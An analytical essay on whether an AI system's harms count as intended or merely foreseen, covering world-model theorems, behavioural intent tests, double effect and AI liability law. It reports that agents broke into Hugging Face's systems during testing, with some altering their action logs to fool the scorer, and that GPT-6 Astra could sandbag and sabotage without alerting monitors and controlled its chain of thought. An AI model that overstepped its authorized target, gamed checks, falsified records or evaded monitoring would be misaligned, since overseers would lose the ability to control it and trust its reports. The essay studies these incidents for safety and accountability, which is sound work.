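*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change must have learned a causal model of them, a model of what affects what and with what probability. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. If she can still make good decisions there, and after any other change of this kind, she must know roughly how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

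The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an AI system inspects fields for blight. It loses 3 points for missing a blighted field and 1 point for a false alarm, so it should raise the alarm whenever the probability of blight is above 1/4. We tell it that somebody has infected a small random share of the fields, and we gradually increase that share. It starts raising the alarm when the share reaches 1/16. If *p* is the normal rate of blight, then 1/16 + (15/16)*p* = 1/4, so the system is acting as if *p* is 1/5. Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all tasks of the kind they study, asking enough questions like this reveals the causal model of an agent that always decides optimally. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may leave out weak causal links.

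The theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's utility, either directly or through other variables. If flooded homes don't affect the dam controller's utility, the theorem doesn't cover them. The controller could run the turbines perfectly without learning that anyone lives downstream. It might have learned this anyway, but the theorem gives us no reason to expect that.

A causal diagram can rule out an intention to flood the homes only if the homes don't affect the controller's utility, but then we can't be sure that the controller foresees the flood. Making it count flooded homes as a loss would give it a reason to predict them, but the diagram could then no longer rule out the intention.

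The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the controller, because it covers only tasks like inspecting fields, in which the agent's decision doesn't change the conditions that determine how well it does. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it to agents that act on the world, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proof. But side effects result from an agent's actions, so agents that act on the world are the ones that matter here.

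### What a general agent has to learn

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act on the world. The environment is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each action leads to a new state with some probability. A goal can be to reach a certain state or to complete a chain of sub-goals. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to carry out a series of repairs in order, or else find an engineer and report the fault.

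Let *n* be the length of the longest chains the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal of up to that length is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, then anyone who can query the agent's policy can work out an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

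The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. We could have a dam controller open the gate a hundred times and let it choose between flooding the lower road at most thirty times and flooding it more than thirty times. A competent controller will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we raise the cutoff from thirty and its choice switches at about forty, the road floods about 40% of the time.

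This theorem covers every part of the state, including the homes, because it assumes more about the agent. The agent must be good at achieving goals about any state, so it must be able to flood the homes or keep them dry on request. A controller that can only generate power doesn't meet this condition. A general-purpose system that can follow any instruction about the valley comes much closer, and it has to encode what the gate does to the homes because an instruction might involve them. Whether a system has information about side effects therefore depends more on the range of things it can do than on its skill at any one of them.

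The agent also has to plan ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities.

The theorem shows that the information is somewhere in the agent's policy. As the paper acknowledges, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A driver may know that the road ahead passes a school but not think of the school while racing to the airport. Similarly, a general-purpose system might encode the flood without predicting it when it opens the gate for power. If so, it doesn't intend the flood even on Sidgwick's definition, which requires the agent to have foreseen the result.

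### How far is this from near-perfect foresight?

Suppose an agent can handle chains of 50 sub-goals, with a success rate within 4% of the best possible. The formula then gives these limits on the error in a single predicted step:

| True probability | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0065 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0 |

If opening the gate is certain to flood the homes at the very next step, the agent's policy has to reflect that exactly. If the chance is 10%, its policy might reflect anything from about 4% to 16%. If the chance is one in a thousand, the permitted error is more than six times the probability, so the agent could treat the flood as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn rare events like this. The agent would have to handle chains of about 5,000 sub-goals, always matching the best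 possible success rate, to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point when the chance is 50%. Real agents may predict better than the theorem guarantees, but competence alone doesn't imply near-perfect foresight.

Harms can also be many steps away. If an agent has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 37% chance of predicting a hundred steps in a row correctly.

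Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities. As they trained the agent on more data, it could handle longer chains of goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the length of the chain. The error fell even though the agent always failed at some goals, so the method can work when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. But a river valley has far more than 20 states, and the theorem also assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, which it can't do in a valley. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the general conclusion survives without full observation.

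Engineers can also give an agent an explicit world model, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that such models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful for prediction and decision-making. A model designed for generating power could therefore leave out the homes. For agents built on language models, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that research has neglected predicting the environment and focused almost entirely on how these agents choose their actions.

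Forecasting contests supply the questions, but a system about to act has to think of them itself, so a high score wouldn't show that it foresees its own side effects. It might estimate the chance of a flood accurately when asked, yet open a floodgate without considering whether that would cause one. In a better test, the system would list the consequences of its plan, with probabilities, and testers would then run the plan in a simulation. They would need to count the consequences it left out as well as check its probabilities, because otherwise it could get full marks for fifty accurate predictions that didn't mention a flood.

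### Fixing an outcome

Even if we knew everything a system foresaw, we would still have to find out which results it was acting for. The guarantee test compares utilities we usually can't see, but Ward and colleagues also give a version that requires only observing behaviour. We arrange for an outcome to happen whatever the system does, and see whether the system changes its plan. If it does, the outcome was at least part of its reason for acting. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with their original definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches plans only when it gains from switching.

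Their first demonstration uses other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right. An AI agent trained only on these levels learned to run to the right, and it kept running to the end of the level when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, even directly in front of it. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second agent had intended to get the coin and the first had not.

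So for the first agent, collecting the coin was a side effect of reaching the end of the level. Anyone who watched it only on the standard levels would have thought it wanted the coin. But Ward and colleagues caution that, because they didn't test every combination of outcomes, the experiment shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself.

The researchers also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. By the behavioural test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get him to seek help.

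In another example, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if he had mentioned an apple. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered him towards "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once he had said "monkey", so the test detects means as well as ends.

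The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to the name of a fruit. The heart attack example has no such control. We could be more confident about that example if GPT-4's advice stayed the same when the user added an irrelevant fact.

### When a change of course misleads

One of the GPT-4 results is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English when a user asked, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. The test seems to imply that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make it.

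Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. If so, it did not intend to teach the user to make an explosive. It was like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian he ran over was his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful because the user named the explosive. In that case, they say, it may have intended to teach him.

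Even on the second explanation, the refusal is weak evidence of that intention. An agent that wanted the user to know how to make the explosive would lose interest in translating once he knew, but it would have no new reason to refuse. GPT-4 seems to have refused because it found an objection to translating, not because it lost a motive for it. A sentence meant to fix an outcome also gives the model other information. Testers could reduce this problem by fixing the same outcome in several ways, including some that don't name the explosive.

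A similar problem can arise without language. Suppose the dam controller can open the gate halfway, which earns 6 points for power and loses 1 for flooding a few homes, or fully, which earns 10 points for power and loses 8 for flooding many homes. It opens the gate halfway, because 6 − 1 = 5 is better than 10 − 8 = 2. Now suppose that the same few homes, and no others, will flood whatever it does. Opening the gate fully then scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the controller does that instead. By the test, this change means it intended to flood the few homes, even though it had opened the gate only halfway to keep the number of flooded homes down.

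We can avoid this mistake by looking at how the controller's behaviour changes. If a flood is guaranteed, this controller opens the gate further, whereas one that aims to drive the residents out leaves it shut. We could also tell the two apart by preventing the flood, as the engineers' wall did.

None of this shows whether an indifferent controller foresaw the flood. A controller that knows about the homes but doesn't care about them will behave exactly like one that has no information about them. To find out whether it has the information, we would have to give it a goal that involves the homes, as Richens and colleagues do with their either-or goals. Even if it achieved that goal, this wouldn't show that it had considered the homes when its only goal was to generate power.

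### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators then had to judge what the agents were trying to achieve. After OpenAI's first account, the news site The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

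METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a correct solution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The investigators had the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

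Even with this correction, the break-in was a means rather than a side effect. The agents used it to get either the answers or information about the scorer, so they intended it on a reasons account as well as on Sidgwick's definition. But the correction affects what might have stopped them. Removing the answers from Hugging Face's systems would have taken away their reason to attack if they wanted the answers, but not if they wanted to understand the scorer.

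According to Redwood Research (2026), the agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined in anyway because they thought it would help the other agents, whom they were generally inclined to help. They recognized the attack's wrongness, but it was neither their end nor their means.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments because the results might help the group, accepting that an unsuccessful experiment would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks. Failing did nothing to produce the results, so it was a foreseen side effect of the kind the dam controller's flood is meant to illustrate.

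The investigators drew a similar distinction about deception. Many agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and a few succeeded on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But the alterations could also mislead anyone who later read the records, including the investigators.

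The incident also shows how far these agents were from near-perfect foresight. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and about 700 of them joined an attack whose main purpose was to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours.

The finding about motive is tentative. The inquiry was brief, and the records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the analysis. About 7% of the records they assessed contained successful alterations. Motives can also differ within a group, so a summary of what hundreds of agents mainly wanted may be wrong about a particular agent.

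OpenAI later built a test based on the incident to check whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while its newer model GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures measure how often a model goes beyond its target, but not its purpose in doing so. The testers could learn more about its purpose by guaranteeing the model a passing score and seeing whether it still went after the forbidden target.

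### Can we trust what a model writes?

METR's judgement about motive relied heavily on the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a task. Reading it is the nearest thing we have to asking a machine Anscombe's question "Why?", and it is often informative. But a model's account of its own intentions, like a person's, isn't conclusive.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra is harder to monitor by reading its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking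 text. It adds that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall. Even so, it concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

What a model writes is better evidence about its foresight than what it leaves out. If a controller writes "this will flood the homes" before opening the gate, we have good reason to think it foresaw the flood. If it writes nothing about the homes, it may not have predicted the flood, or it may have predicted it and either judged it irrelevant or withheld the prediction. As models gain more control over what they write, withholding becomes harder to dismiss as an explanation.

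A model's silence about its purposes is ambiguous in the same way. If it writes only about electricity, it may be acting only for electricity, or it may also aim to flood the homes and have learned not to say so. Stated purposes can mislead too. Anscombe objected to people who tried to make an act lawful by telling themselves a suitable story about what they were doing, and a model that has learned that people read its output has a reason to tell them such a story.

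Written reasoning may also become less informative even if no model tries to hide anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers" in Astra, a design that repeats some of the model's internal computation before it produces any text. They worried less about Astra than about future models, whose reasoning could become completely opaque to people if other companies adopt the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

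Behavioural tests don't depend on a model's reasoning being honest or readable, but a capable model might recognise that it is being tested. A model that can do badly on purpose without being caught might also keep its behaviour the same when a tester fixes an outcome. The tester would have to make the change look like an ordinary event, such as a power station coming back into service or a wall going up around the homes.

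## Does better prediction take away the excuse of incidental harm?

Suppose the dam floods the homes, and the company that runs it says, "The flood was only a side effect." The company could mean that nobody foresaw the flood, that nobody opened the gate in order to flood the homes, or that it couldn't generate the power without the flood and the power was worth the harm.

Saying that nobody foresaw the flood is an *excuse*, which admits that something went wrong but denies or reduces the blame. The other two claims belong to a *justification*, which denies that opening the gate was wrong, and each usually depends on the other. In the version of double effect that McMahan (2009) discusses in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, a harm must be unintended, unavoidable and proportionate to the good. A company that shows only that it wasn't trying to flood anyone has given part of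 this justification, because an unintended flood can still do far more harm than good.

### What foresight does to the plea

If the controller has near-perfect foresight, it predicted the flood, so nobody can defend it by saying the flood was unforeseen. (The people who run it may still say that they themselves didn't foresee it.) But the controller may still not have been aiming at the flood.

Foresight also makes it harder to show that the flood was unavoidable. Suppose the controller can release the water on any of ten schedules, all of which generate the same power. Each day, one of them would flood the homes, but which one depends on the state of the river. A controller that can't predict the river runs a one-in-ten risk of flooding the homes whichever schedule it picks, and it can't reduce that risk without giving up the power. If it can predict the river, it can identify the nine safe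 schedules, so picking the tenth would flood the homes without generating any extra power.

Better prediction can sometimes help the company. If the controller checks all ten schedules and finds that every one will flood the homes, the company has good evidence that it couldn't have generated the power without a flood. Better prediction may also make the benefits more certain. A bomber who knows that destroying a munitions plant will end the war has a stronger case than one who only hopes it will. But a controller that can predict the effects of more plans is more likely to find one that does less harm. If it finds one and doesn't use it, the company has to explain why.

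The company could have avoided the flood by leaving the gate shut. When it calls the flood unavoidable, it means that avoiding it would have meant giving up too much, so we need some way to take that loss into account.

### How blame grows with probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a formula for this, which they call the *degree of blameworthiness*. To apply it, we compare the action the agent took with an alternative. Let δ be the amount by which the action made the harm more likely than the alternative would have, or 0 if it didn't make the harm more likely. We then reduce δ according to how much more the alternative would have cost:

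blame = δ × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

If the alternative would have cost no more, the extra cost is 0. We choose *N* to be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger *N* makes costs matter less. We repeat the calculation for every alternative, and the highest result is the agent's degree of blame for the harm.

Blame is reduced when the alternative would have required a great sacrifice, as in Bob's case. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. Bob's choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him, because the alternative was his own death.

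For the dam, let the alternative be leaving the gate shut, which is certain to keep the homes dry. With invented costs, the degrees of blame are:

| Chance of flood if the gate opens | Shutting it costs no more | Shutting it costs 5 more, *N* = 20 | Shutting it costs 5 more, *N* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In each column, blame rises tenfold as the probability of the flood goes from 10% to 100%, even if the flood is a side effect in both rows.

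The formula also reflects the point about the ten schedules. When the controller can't predict the river, switching to another schedule wouldn't make a flood any less likely, so the only useful comparison is with leaving the gate shut. If that costs 5 more and *N* is 20, the degree of blame is 0.075. If the controller can predict the river and still picks the schedule that floods the homes, we can compare that schedule with a safe one that costs no more, and the degree of blame is 1.

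A high degree of blame for a particular harm doesn't mean that the agent acted wrongly overall. By this measure, a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even if she was right to pull the lever. The degree of blame measures how much she has to justify. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also admit that the modeller has some freedom to decide what counts as a cost. A company that counts lost electricity as a cost of leaving the gate shut will calculate a lower degree of blame than a critic who doesn't.

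We can also judge agents by the probability they would have assigned if they had checked the information available to them, rather than the one they had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. The doctor thought the drug was safe, but only because he was too lazy to read its warnings. They would judge him by the probability he would have assigned if he had read them. Similarly, if the dam's operators thought the risk was 0.1 because they never looked at their own controller's forecast, which put it at 1, we could reasonably judge them by the forecast.

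Near-perfect foresight can also lower an agent's degree of blame. Suppose a river has ten dams, and the homes will flood if any three of them release water. Each controller correctly predicts that the other nine will open their gates. Opening its own gate then makes the flood no more likely, so each controller's degree of blame is 0, even though together they flood the valley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem in which fishermen exhaust a fishery. They suggest treating the group as a single agent, whose degree of blame would be close to 1, but they leave open how to divide that blame among the members.

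### Does it matter what the agent was aiming at?

Even if the company shows that the flood was unavoidable and proportionate, defenders of double effect would ask whether anyone intended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine hold that killing an innocent person for the sake of a good end is never permissible. The American philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, however, think that an agent's intention doesn't affect whether an act is permissible, except in special cases.

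McMahan replies to both of them. To sharpen the question, he compares two bombers who do exactly the same thing, which is to bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. Terror Bomber, however, chooses the facility only because blowing it up is the best way to destroy the hospital. Thomson imagines one of these pilots asking whether he may drop his bombs. She thinks it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend, as if he could find the answer by examining his own intentions.

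McMahan answers that a pilot who wants to do the right thing usually won't have settled on an intention until he has decided what is permissible, so he may not yet have an intention to examine. Terror Bomber already has a plan, and we can tell him that he must not drop the bombs for the reason he has. This makes the advice sound less odd, but it doesn't explain why his reason makes the bombing wrong when another pilot could permissibly drop the same bombs.

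Thomson also describes a man called Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that it is surely permissible for him to give it to her. McMahan points out that an act can be permissible given the facts but impermissible given what the agent believes. Thomson's example has little bearing on an agent with near-perfect foresight, which would hardly ever be so badly mistaken about what it was doing.

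Scanlon argues that questions of permissibility apply only to what an agent can choose, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. In his example, a woman hates a man but saves him because her political rival would inherit money from him if he died. She can't make herself do it out of kindness, but surely she may save him. McMahan replies that her reason is unattractive but not wrongful, and that people who think intention matters need only forbid wrongful reasons.

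He also uses Scanlon's own principle to argue against Scanlon. Suppose a man could save a stranger with almost no sacrifice, but he would gain nothing by it and doesn't see her need as a reason to act. If he can't choose to see it as a reason, it seems he can't choose to save her. By Scanlon's principle, he would then do nothing wrong by letting her die, which is very hard to believe.

A dam controller can't choose its reasons either, if its designers have fixed how it ranks outcomes. But the designers could have chosen a different ranking. Even if Scanlon is right, we can still ask whether they were permitted to build a controller that opens the gate in order to drive people out of their homes.

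Frances Kamm, another American philosopher, looks at the question from the victims' side. She thinks that if the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, the people in the hospital can't object to the terror bomber doing the same just because his reason is bad, since his reason makes no difference to what happens to them.

McMahan thinks this would prove too much. Suppose a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You could stop her by shooting her, but your gun's recoil would break several of your bones, so you are permitted not to. You then realize that the man's organs could save several other people, but the murderer might damage them. So you shoot the man in the head before she can, breaking your bones anyway. He is no worse off than if you had let the murderer kill him, yet most of us think you have wronged him.

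Most philosophers who reject consequentialism accept that killing is often worse than letting someone die, and the case suggests that it can be worse even when the victim would die either way. If so, a fact about what the agent does can make an act wrong without making the victim worse off, and facts about intention might do the same. A consequentialist can deny that killing him was wrong. The case also weakens only one argument against the moral relevance of intention, and doesn't show that intention matters.

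They also disagree about the loop trolley case, in which the trolley stops only if it hits the man on the side track. Thomson thinks a bystander may divert the trolley there too, because an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference. McMahan asks what the bystander should do if, after pulling the lever, she finds that she can free the man in time. In the ordinary case, she must obviously free him. In the loop case, the five people she was trying to save would die if she did. McMahan thinks she must free him anyway, and therefore doubts that she was allowed to send the trolley towards him. Someone who shares Thomson's view of the loop may not agree that she has to free him.

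These arguments don't settle the dispute. McMahan gives good reasons not to dismiss the distinction, but he relies on judgements about cases that some of his opponents don't share. He also thinks supporters of double effect are now probably a minority among moral philosophers.

### Equal responsibility and unequal wrongs

Consequentialists often argue that people are just as responsible for the harm they foresee as for the harm they intend, and that intention therefore makes no moral difference to the act. Oakley and Cocking (1994), in *Consequentialism, Moral Responsibility, and the Intention/Foresight Distinction*, reply that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true. They cite Helga Kuhse, who thinks what matters is that the agent freely chooses a state of affairs that includes the harm over one that doesn't. This is close to Sidgwick's view that we choose the results we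 foresee.

Someone can be fully responsible for two acts without the acts being equally wrong, as with breaking a promise and breaking someone's leg. Likewise, near-perfect foresight might make someone fully responsible both for a flood meant to drive people out and for one that is a by-product of generating power, but we would still need another argument to show that the two are equally wrong.

Some consequentialists accept that an agent's intention tells us something about the agent, but deny that it affects the act. Oakley and Cocking think this separates our judgements of people too sharply from our judgements of what they do. Cavanaugh describes the disagreement between Thomson and Anscombe in similar terms. Thomson thinks the distinction between intending and foreseeing helps us judge agents, while Anscombe uses it to judge acts, and Cavanaugh sides with Anscombe.

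For a machine, the need to judge the agent may be reason enough to keep the distinction between intention and foresight. Suppose opening the gate was the right thing to do, but the controller did it to drive out the residents. Even if Thomson is right that this purpose didn't make the act wrong, the operators would be foolish to leave the controller in charge afterwards.

The company needs to show that the flood was unavoidable and proportionate, whether or not intention affects permissibility. Thomson and Scanlon would judge the flood by facts of that kind, and McMahan requires them as well as an acceptable intention. Near-perfect foresight can therefore make the flood harder to justify on either view.

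### Whose excuse is it?

The people who built or run the controller, not the controller itself, would have to answer for the flood. McMahan describes a military commander who has to pick a pilot for a justified raid. One pilot would bomb the target for the right reason but would probably miss. The other is very accurate but would bomb it only to kill the children in the hospital next door. McMahan thinks the commander may send the accurate pilot, because the pilot is responsible for his or her own intentions.

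A company that installed a vindictive but accurate dam controller couldn't rely on this argument so easily. The pilot can answer for his own intentions, but Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that an AI system can show enough purpose to matter legally without being "a candidate for blame". The company may also have given the controller its aims.

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence about foreseeability, so a company could try to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

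In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare AI programs to agents that create risks but have no intentions of their own. They argue that courts should judge the people and companies behind these programs by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, rather than ask what the machine intended. For example, if a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, a court should ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent this, as it would with a defective product.

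Ayres and Balkin think the best reasons for considering a human defendant's state of mind don't apply to AI. People who might be punished for an innocent mistake may be afraid to speak, so the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty state of mind. A program has no such fear. Its owners might, but Ayres and Balkin would hold them only to reasonable care in many cases. They also don't want a company to be held to a lower standard of care because it replaced a human with a machine.

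They also propose that, where the law requires an intention, it should *presume* that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Like the "substantially certain" rule in American tort law, this presumption can help a court decide who pays, but we can't use it to determine which dam controller the company installed.

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on five factors. Two are evidence about what the system is doing: how much it acts on its own initiative, and whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles. The other three are whether the system leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky or vulnerable the setting is. Those three may be good reasons to hold a company liable, but they aren't evidence of what the system was aiming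 at; moving a controller from a reservoir to a hospital, for example, doesn't change its purpose.

### Reading intent and foresight from the system

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that courts should examine the AI system more closely to judge the people behind it. They propose three kinds of evidence: the system's goals as a substitute for intent, its predictions as a substitute for foresight, and its safety features as a measure of its designers' care. These roughly match the three things a company might mean when it calls a harm a side effect.

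To illustrate the problem, they describe a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. To write it, the system sends out other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say that the system chose to copy the material by itself. A court that looked only for a person who planned the copying might not find one.

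Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, the court could look at what the system had predicted. If the system had logged a harm as likely, its developer couldn't claim that the harm was unforeseeable, just as a drug company can't claim this about a side effect that appeared in its own trials. This would hold even if the developer hadn't read the logs. Better prediction would therefore leave developers with fewer harms they could call unforeseeable.

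It may also encourage companies not to keep such logs, since a developer could avoid creating evidence against itself by building a system that never records the harms it predicts. Courts could remove this advantage by also asking what the system would have predicted if asked. Mukherjee and Chang partly do this by counting knowledge that a system has absorbed from its training data. But a large language model's training data covers almost every kind of harm, so a court would need to limit this rule to avoid making almost everything foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave the details to the courts.

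Mukherjee and Chang assess intent by looking at what the developer designed the system to achieve. If the developer rewarded it for getting round copyright protection, that would be evidence of a specific intent to infringe. If the goal was to "maximize user engagement at all costs" and the system produced addictive content, the evidence would point more towards recklessness or negligence. The design goal is sensible evidence about the developer but weaker evidence about the system, because a trained system can end up pursuing something its designers didn't have in mind. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

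*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the Functional Intentionality Test to measure how much an AI system behaves like an intentional agent. The test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence. The average score places the system at one of five levels, and systems at higher levels should get more supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari call the test "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". They haven't yet shown that different people would give the same system the same score, and they warn that systems might behave differently when tested.

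The test usefully scores foresight and purpose separately, but then averages the scores. Suppose a system scores 3 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0. Its average is 2.4, which puts it at level 2. If its foresight score alone rises to 4, its average becomes 3.2, which puts it at level 3. That may be a good reason to supervise it more closely, but it doesn't show that the system now intends more of the harm it causes. We also can't tell from the purpose score whether a particular harm was part of that purpose. Both dam controllers pursue a stable objective, so they could get identical scores on all five features even though only one of them is trying to flood the homes.

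Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that developers could lower a system's level by limiting how far ahead it plans, and so how much it foresees. This might be a useful precaution for a system that plots against people. A power controller that couldn't predict what would happen to the homes would also have a lower level, but it would be more likely to flood them by mistake, and the company could again say that nobody foresaw the flood.
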